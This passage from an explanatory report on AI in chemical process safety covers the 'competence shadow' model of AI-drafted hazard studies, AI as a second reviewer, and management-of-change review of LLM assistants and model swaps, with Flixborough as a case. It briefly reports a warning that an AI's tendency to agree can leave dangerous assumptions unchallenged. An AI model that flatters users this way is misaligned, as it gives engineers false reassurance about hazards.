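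This case is better evidence about omissions. A reviewer could have carefully read every document the agents produced, corrected the mistakes, and still not noticed that there was no validation study. Noticing this required knowing beforehand what a drug manufacturer needs, and the people most tempted to let an AI agent handle compliance lack that knowledge. An established plant has a quality department, but its reviewers can also overlook what a draft leaves out.

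### How an AI draft could narrow the reviewer's thinking

Siddique, an independent researcher, proposed a theory of this effect in March 2026. The "competence shadow" is the narrowing of an engineer's thinking after reading an AI-generated analysis. Siddique describes four mechanisms:

- The draft sets the categories, so engineers find it harder to think of hazards that do not fit them. A draft organised by equipment failures might draw attention away from a wrongly concentrated delivery.
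- Engineers spend most of their time checking what the draft contains, because that work has a clear end, and little time looking for what it lacks.
- Engineers doubt their own findings when the AI did not also find them, and drop some of them.
- Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the time for the whole study.

The model starts with an engineer who finds 85 percent of the hazards alone and an AI that finds 65 percent. It gives each mechanism a factor for how much of the engineer's ability remains, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 respectively, and multiplies them to get about 0.10. If the AI drafts first and the engineer reviews the draft, they find

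$$Q = q_{AI} + (1 - q_{AI}) \times 0.10 \times q_h$$

where $q_{AI}$ is the AI's share and $q_h$ the engineer's. The reviewer keeps the AI's 65 percent but finds fewer than one in ten of the hazards it missed, so together they reach 68 percent, well below what the engineer finds alone. Without the four mechanisms the pair would find 95 percent. Siddique then compares other ways of working.

| Way of working | Hazards found in Siddique's example |
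|---|---|
| One engineer alone | 85% |
| AI drafts, one engineer reviews | 68% |
| Engineer analyses, AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their results | 88% |
| Engineer finishes, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

### What Siddique assumed and what others measured

Siddique chose these percentages to illustrate moderate effects and states that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The evidence for the mechanisms comes from other work, including research on automation bias in aviation. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, those using AI did 19 percentage points worse on a task beyond the AI's abilities. A hazard study may be less vulnerable to this effect because a team carries it out over several weeks using a fixed method.

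Siddique reports that an AI draft does no harm only if the AI finds at least 74 percent of the hazards by itself, but the paper's formula gives 84 percent. The 88 percent for separate work comes almost entirely from having three engineers, because the same formula gives 87.8 percent without the AI. With three engineers reviewing an AI draft, the model gives 73 percent, which is a fairer comparison with the 88 percent.

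The order of work still makes a large difference in the model, and the reason is plausible. An engineer who has not seen a draft cannot be influenced by it. The study by Lee and colleagues also suggests that Siddique's model may overstate the benefit of AI drafts, because the model counts only the real hazards that people find. If two-thirds of a draft's scenarios are invalid, reviewers have to spend time rejecting them.

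Siddique raises a related objection to tool qualification. According to Siddique, the annex on AI-based software tools in the committee draft of ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 treats an AI's output as right or wrong and addresses whether people will catch the errors. A plausible but incomplete hazard list has no wrong entry to catch, so Siddique would qualify the way of working as well as the tool.

### Using AI as a second reviewer

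In the arrangement that scores highest in Siddique's table, the team completes its hazard study first and the AI then looks for gaps. If the AI finds nothing, the plant still has the study it would have had without AI. If it suggests a scenario the team missed, the engineers can judge that scenario having just studied the whole process. Yuning Shentu and Mario Trapp have demonstrated a similar idea with an assistant that suggests further causes for fault trees that engineers have drawn.

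Non-deterministic output is useful for finding missed hazards because engineers can run the LLM several times, with differently worded prompts, and collect all the suggestions. If each run had a 30 percent chance of naming a particular missed hazard, and the runs were independent, five runs would have an 83 percent chance of naming it at least once. In practice the gain would be smaller because runs of one LLM share blind spots. Five worksheets as long as Gemini's would contain about 170 scenarios, most of them invalid or duplicates. At two minutes each, the engineers could sort them in about six hours, a small addition to a study that takes weeks.

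The European Process Safety Centre (EPSC) warned that an AI's tendency to agree could leave dangerous assumptions unchallenged and give false reassurance. A team invites this problem when it gives an LLM its worksheet and asks whether the worksheet is complete. It would do better to give the LLM only the drawings and process data, then compare the LLM's findings with its own. In Siddique's model, removing the influence of the team's worksheet on the AI raises the result from 90 to 92 percent.

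This way of working saves little or no time on the study, so it will disappoint managers who bought the tool to shorten it. If they cut the engineers' time anyway, they could easily lose the benefit. In the model, engineers find fewer hazards in proportion to any cut in their time, so after a cut of more than about 8 percent, engineers with the AI would do worse than engineers alone with the full time. That proportion is a guess, but cutting the time is still a real risk. Engineers might also work less carefully if they expect the AI to catch what they miss.

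Readers cannot tell from a finished worksheet whether engineers or an AI thought of the hazards first. Siddique suggests that safety assessors ask who did what in each part of the analysis, what evidence shows that the AI is capable of the parts it drafted first, and how many of the hazards came from the AI. Companies can answer these questions only if they keep records like those Equinor requires, with the generated rows separate from the team's decisions, and date the team's own list of hazards before anyone runs the LLM.

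## How a new tool enters an established plant: management decisions and control of changes

Plants already use a procedure called management of change (MOC) to decide whether to adopt a new tool. The chemical industry learned that it needed this procedure from an explosion at Flixborough, England, in 1974.

### Four changes at Flixborough

The Nypro works at Flixborough heated cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, to 155°C in six connected reactors, at 8.6 bar above atmospheric pressure. *Flixborough 50 Years On* (Turney, 2024) describes how the plant changed in the months before the explosion. Late in 1973, during a miners' overtime ban, staff switched off the reactors' stirrers to save power, noticed no loss of efficiency and left them off. When Reactor 5 leaked, they sprayed it with cooling water, and nitrates in the water cracked the steel. Early in 1974 the site's mechanical engineer left,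 and the company put an electrical engineer in temporary charge of coordinating maintenance. On 27 March staff found a two-metre crack in Reactor 5.

The managers decided to remove the reactor and connect its neighbours with a pipe. Workers drew the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor, made it in about 30 hours and propped it on scaffolding, and the plant restarted on 1 April. The pipe had a bend in it and a flexible bellows at each end, so the internal pressure exerted a turning force on it. Engineers later calculated that the bellows would probably fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, below the 11.0 bar at which the relief valve opened. According to HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, nobody had made a drawing, done calculations for the bent pipe or the bellows, or pressure-tested the installed pipework. Turney mentions a nitrogen test, but at 9 bar, whereas the British Standard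 required a hydraulic test at 14.3 bar.

On 1 June the bypass pipe broke, and 10 to 15 tonnes of cyclohexane escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. The pipe had held for two months, which showed only that it could withstand normal pressure. A pressure surge during a restart, perhaps caused by water mixing with the hot cyclohexane, may have broken it.

The official inquiry concluded that a competent mechanical engineer would have understood what the pipe needed. A senior engineer at the National Coal Board, which part-owned the plant, had agreed to support the site, but nobody made contact during the work. Nypro had no management of change procedure, so nobody was required to review the stirrers, the cooling water, the engineer's departure or the pipe, which was the only one of the four that looked like an engineering project.

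### What the US rule requires

The process safety management (PSM) rule made management of change (MOC) compulsory in 1992 at US plants with enough hazardous chemicals to be covered. The requirement, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), applies when an employer changes the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures of a hazardous process, or changes a building or other facility in a way that affects the process. The employer must address five points before making the change. The table applies them to the Flixborough pipe and to an AI assistant that answers operators' questions about procedures.

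| Point to address | The bypass at Flixborough | An AI assistant for procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Technical basis | Why will a bent pipe between two bellows hold? | Why should the answers match the written procedures? |
| Effect on safety and health | What happens if it breaks at full pressure? | What might an operator do after a wrong answer? |
| Changes to operating procedures | A lower pressure limit while the bypass is in place | When operators must open the procedure itself |
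| Time period | Until a sound reactor is back in place | A pilot with an end date |
| Authorisation | Someone competent to judge stresses in pipework | Someone who knows the process and can refuse |

The employer must also inform and train the people whose work the change affects before it takes effect, and update the plant's safety information and procedures. Under the rule, each company decides who signs off on the change.

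The management-of-change requirement exempts a "replacement in kind", defined as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". A technician can replace a failed pressure transmitter with one of the same range, materials and response time without a review, because the engineers who wrote the specification already determined which properties the transmitter needs. The exemption therefore depends on the specification covering every property that matters.

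### An LLM assistant, step by step

Suppose the owner of the example reactor subscribes to an assistant built on a supplier's large language model (LLM). The assistant answers operators' questions from the site's procedures and drafts revisions to those procedures. The PSM rule does not mention software, so the decisions below are based on a cautious reading of its text.

| Step | Does it need a review? | Who signs | Evidence | Way back |
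|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers try the assistant on old procedures | No, because nobody acts on the answers | Department head | Notes on its mistakes | Close the account |
| Operators consult it in the control room | Yes, because it changes how they receive their instructions | Operations manager and process safety engineer | Test questions with agreed answers | Switch it off and use the written procedures |
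| It drafts a new start-up procedure | Yes, for the procedure | Operations manager, after a process engineer's check | Comparison with the old version, and a walk-through at the reactor | Reissue the old version and retrain |
| The supplier replaces the model | Yes, unless the new model meets a written specification | Operations manager and process safety engineer | The test questions, put to both models | The old model, if the supplier still runs it |
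| The site removes an operator's post | Yes | Site manager and process safety engineer | Timed drills with the smaller crew | Hire and train a replacement, which takes months |

The control-room step is the easiest to approve without enough scrutiny, because the written procedures stay the same. But an operator who follows the assistant's answer is working from a paraphrase of those procedures. Senior operators could test the assistant with 299 questions from shift logs and past incidents, kept in their original wording, after agreeing on the right answers. If it gives no dangerous answers, the site can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of its answers to such questions are dangerous. If operators ask 40 questions a day, a rate of 1 percent would still mean one dangerous answer every two and a half days on average.

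The site has to limit the harm a wrong answer can cause. The assistant could show the relevant page beside each answer and, for alarms and emergencies, open the page without adding any text. Operators should also practise finding the page without the assistant, so that they can still work if the site switches it off.

The drafted procedure can read well and include every instruction but still be wrong. For example, operators must check for unreacted material before they restart a stopped stirrer, but a revised draft might put the restart first. A reviewer who reads only the new text may not notice, but one who compares it with the old version probably will. The employer must also certify every year that the operating procedures are current and accurate, so someone has to formally vouch for the procedure even if its review was hurried.

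### When the supplier changes the model

Months later, the supplier replaces the model but keeps the same on-screen name and price. Any notice goes to whoever manages software licences. Is the new model a replacement in kind?

If the site's only specification is "an assistant that answers questions about procedures", almost any model satisfies it, and the exemption removes the review. If the specification includes the test questions and a pass mark, a new model must pass the test to meet it. The second reading is the sensible one, because engineers can predict how a new transmitter will behave from its data sheet, but can predict very little about a model from its name.

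The site should test a new model on fresh questions as well as the old ones. Engineers may have adjusted the assistant's instructions until the old model answered the old questions well, and the same instructions may work differently with the new model. By then the site has months of real questions in its logs from which to draw a fresh sample. It also needs to tell operators about the change, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes, because they have learned where the old one was unreliable and will otherwise keep double-checking the wrong things.

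The plant may be unable to reverse the change if the supplier retires the old model, so the contract has to require notice, a period in which both models are available, and the right to choose between them. The site could also ask the assistant the same 20 questions every morning and have someone review any answer whose substance changes. Comparing the exact wording would raise false alarms, since hosted models often vary anyway. A nuclear operator would review the same update under 10 CFR 50.59 and face the same question about what the original approval had specified.

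### Software that nobody calls a plant change

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) observes that companies too often treat management of change (MOC) as mainly an engineering activity and neglect changes that engineers do not lead. Its prime example is the water hose at Flixborough. Office software is another change that engineers often do not lead. Finance, IT security and the legal department may each review an LLM subscription properly without anyone asking what an operator would do with a wrong answer.

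Some software enters a plant without going through even those departments. Michigan Tech's *AI in EHS*, a set of safety slides from August 2026, warns of employees using personal AI accounts on work computers without oversight. A maintenance planner might paste inspection records into a chatbot, ask which relief valves can wait another year, and copy the answer into next year's schedule. Under the rule, this is a change to the plant's inspection procedures, but because it looks like ordinary planning, it would be reviewed only if somebody noticed that the intervals had changed. Purolea, the drug maker that let AI agents write its specifications, did no such review.

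Companies can close this gap by asking what a tool's output could change, instead of where the software runs. Shah (2026), in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, advises treating AI deployment as a change in its own right, with an accountable owner, a limited pilot, a hazard assessment, and consultation with the affected workers before and after launch. *AI in chemical engineering*, a 2026 review, likewise says that plants must treat AI models like any other engineered system.

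If a plant required a form for every chatbot query, people would stop filling it in. Cortis, Edman and colleagues (2026), in *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, written for the federation Engineers Europe, propose three tiers of review instead. Formatting or clarifying text needs a basic review. Technical summaries need a competent engineer to cross-check them. Anything that influences design decisions, safety-critical elements, compliance or formal sign-off needs verification, traceability to its sources and independent review. A plant could approve a class of low-risk uses once, but it should classify uses by document as well as by task, because clarifying the text of an emergency procedure belongs in the top tier.

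### Why managements adopt

Managers most readily give retirements as the reason for adopting a new tool. Jenkins (2026), in *Frontiers in Digital Transformation*, reports that speakers at an industry forum in February discussed losing plants' unwritten knowledge to a wave of retirements. Chemical Engineering's *The expanding role of AI in process operations* suggests that generative AI could capture and organise what those workers know, and describes a Celanese plant in Texas where staff now query plant data in ordinary language. This can work for knowledge that people have written down or can explain, but it helps less with skills such as an operator's ability to hear that a pump sounds wrong.

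Process manufacturers expect digital projects to cut their plants' operating costs by an average of 12 percent within three years, according to IoT Analytics' *State of digital in process manufacturing* (2026), which surveyed 120 senior people. Results so far give reason for doubt. Industry Today's *AI Goes Mainstream on the Factory Floor* reports a survey of 2,234 maintenance and operations leaders in the United States and Canada, in which 79 percent of maintenance teams saw no drop in unplanned downtime from a year earlier, despite a surge in new tools. It attributes this more to labour shortages and weak transfer of knowledge than to the technology, and the survey can't show what downtime would have been without the tools.

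Company targets add to the pressure on site managers. Dow (2026) announced in January that it aimed to add at least $2 billion to its operating earnings, partly through AI and automation. A site manager who must deliver a share of such a sum has a reason to start an AI project before anyone has identified a problem for it to solve. Suppliers can also point to a showcase project, as Honeywell does with the Borouge control room.

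### Why engineers hold back

Safety staff as a group do not reject AI. Wolters Kluwer's *Workplace safety leaders are adopting AI, but warn guardrails are needed* (2026) reports a survey of 1,053 US safety leaders and professionals, conducted with the National Safety Council. More than 80 percent said their organisations were ready to adopt AI, and 90 percent had at least one concern, with overreliance among those raised. Wolters Kluwer's *Evaluating AI adoption for EHS across US industries* (2026) places energy, chemicals, and oil and gas among the leading adopters. The company sells safety software, so it has an interest in finding its customers ready, but that makes its finding that 90 percent have concerns more believable.

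Some of the resistance is about jobs. Rhymer reports in *Is AI Really Coming for Your Job?* that nearly two-thirds of those attending a panel at a British chemical engineering conference felt threatened by AI, and that much of the discussion was about entry-level posts. Entry-level work also matters for safety, because engineers learn to judge procedures by writing them. A company that gives that work to an LLM may have few people able to check a procedure in fifteen years' time.

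Engineers also lack the kind of evidence they are used to. They can ask a valve maker for failure rates, but the supplier of an AI assistant can rarely say how often it gives dangerous answers about a particular plant's procedures. Rules do not fill this gap. In *Safe AI innovation needs robust regulation, warns IChemE roundtable*, Majid reports that industry leaders at the meeting pointed to a lack of regulation to inform safe practice.

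An LLM can appear to save more time than it does if managers do not allow enough time for review. Suppose an engineer takes 10 hours to write a procedure and a colleague takes 2 to review it. With an LLM, the engineer spends 1 hour on the request, but a proper review takes 6 because the colleague can no longer ask the author why a step is there. The total falls from 12 hours to 7, saving 5. If the manager still allows only 2 hours for review, the saving appears to be 9 hours, but 4 of those are necessary checking that was not done.

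### Who answers for AI-assisted work

Professional bodies agree that engineers remain responsible for work done with AI. Cortis and colleagues state that signing off engineering work is a personal responsibility that cannot be delegated to a tool, and that using AI transfers no liability. Engineers should approve only work they understand well enough to justify. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), written for US engineering firms, also holds the licensed engineer responsible however a project uses AI.

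*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, from the US National Society of Professional Engineers, examines the case of Engineer A, who had always relied on a mentor, now newly retired, to review drafts. Engineer A used AI tools to write a report on groundwater contamination and to draft plans for changes to the site's infrastructure, then checked the report thoroughly but only skimmed the plans. The client found that the plans had wrong dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

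The society's ethics board found that Engineer A had acted unethically by failing to keep "responsible charge" of the work before sealing it. It did not object to the drafting tool itself. Under the society's definition, an engineer in responsible charge takes part from conception to completion, and reviewing drawings afterwards without involvement in the design does not count. This standard is demanding when, as is common, an LLM drafts and an engineer signs. The engineer would have to set the constraints beforehand, challenge the draft, and understand why each part is there. The board found no general duty to tell the client about the AI, though it favoured disclosure where AI plays a substantial role.

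Many US states exempt engineers who work for a manufacturer from licensing, so chemical plants don't usually rely on a licensed engineer's seal as a safeguard. The PSM rule puts its duties on the employer, so OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, would cite the company rather than the person who signed the MOC form. But that person still has to live with having signed it if an accident follows. Managers choose the tool and set the hours for checking, while engineers sign for the result. Engineers' reluctance to sign under those terms is reasonable, and a company can reduce it by letting whoever signs decide how long the check takes.

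### When people leave because a tool is coming

Dow's January plan would cut about 4,500 jobs, 13 percent of its workforce. The company declined to specify how many cuts were due to AI or how it would deploy the technology, according to Chemical Processing's *Dow to Cut 4,500 Jobs in AI-Driven Restructuring Plan* (2026). In September, *In the wake of a petrochemical boom, companies now plan layoffs* (Gibbons, 2026) reported further cuts at Dow, Westlake and Eastman and attributed them to overbuilding and Chinese competition as well as labour-saving technology. These reports show companies promising savings before they can describe the tool, but they don't show that any company has replaced control-room operators with AI.

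In *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), OSHA told its regional administrators that changes in staffing levels, experience, contracting or budgets need a management-of-change (MOC) review if they lead to changes in a covered process or its procedures. For example, if a company cuts the number of operators, those who remain may be unable to follow the existing procedures, and the review has to show that they can run the plant safely in normal operation and in an emergency. Changes to corporate or administrative staff whose duties do not relate to operations or maintenance need no review.

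The US Chemical Safety Board wanted OSHA's rule to cover organisational changes explicitly. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, the board found that mergers, reorganisations and budget cuts had greatly increased the risk there. A 2002 survey had found that only 44 percent of chemical companies assessed organisational changes in their management-of-change programmes. OSHA replied that the rule already covered such changes and issued a memorandum. The board rated that response unacceptable in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013), because a memorandum is less permanent than a rule and might not give employers fair warning. In *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, an employment lawyer at Fisher Phillips guessed that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel managers had read the memorandum.

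The layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for the example reactor assumes that the operator fails to respond to one alarm in ten. Suppose the site introduces the assistant and then has one operator cover two units. If that operator now misses one alarm in three, then even with the same equipment and a perfectly working assistant, the calculated frequency of a burst vessel rises from about 0.9 to 2.9 per million years, above the company's limit of 2.

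Some less obvious jobs also protect the plant. A document clerk notices that a drawing is out of date, and a planner remembers that the same pump failed last spring, though neither task is in their job descriptions. The exemption in the OSHA memorandum should not apply to a head-office engineer who checks relief-valve calculations for six sites, because that work relates to operations, even if the engineer may look like corporate staff. The people who review the AI tool's output matter most, because the company probably approved the tool with human review as the safeguard against its mistakes. If the company then cuts those reviewers, it removes the condition on which it approved the tool.

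Adopting a software assistant and changing staffing need separate reviews, because a site can switch the assistant off in a minute but takes months or years to replace an experienced operator. The staffing review should wait until the tool has a record at that plant, including shifts when it was unavailable.

### The risk of refusing

Supporters of the tools reply that plants are not automatically safe without them. Industrial News' *AI adoption rises as process safety pressures deepen* (2025) reports a survey of 300 senior process safety professionals by the software company Sphera. The main pressures it identified were ageing equipment, loss of experience and growing complexity. The share of respondents who were confident about reducing their exposure to major accidents fell from 35 percent in 2024 to 27 percent in 2025. Experts will retire whether or not their employer buys the tools.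 Where a company forbids AI and offers no alternative, some staff will use it through personal accounts, where nobody can test it or keep records.

An LLM used as a second reviewer might have identified the sugar decomposition hazard that the Louisville team missed in 2008, though nobody has tested this.

The survey evidence is weaker than the argument. Sphera sells process safety software, its survey measured opinions, not accidents, and the company acknowledges in its own report that a decade of better software has not brought a matching fall in incidents. Companies that hire outside firms to manage process safety were more likely to use AI (52 percent against 29 percent) and more confident, but they may have had more money to spend. Doubt about existing protection is a reason to improve it, but hiring another engineer or testing valves more often might do more than an AI assistant.

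Before buying the assistant, a plant can estimate the risk of going without it by having experienced operators take 50 procedures to the equipment, walk through each one, and count those with a wrong or missing step. If they find two, the tool has little to correct and can easily make things worse. If they find twenty, the plant is already running on bad instructions, and managers who leave them alone are choosing to accept that risk. An assistant that answers questions from those procedures would repeat their mistakes, so the plant would do better to start with the drafting tool, have people check each revision at the equipment, and walk through another 50 procedures a year later.
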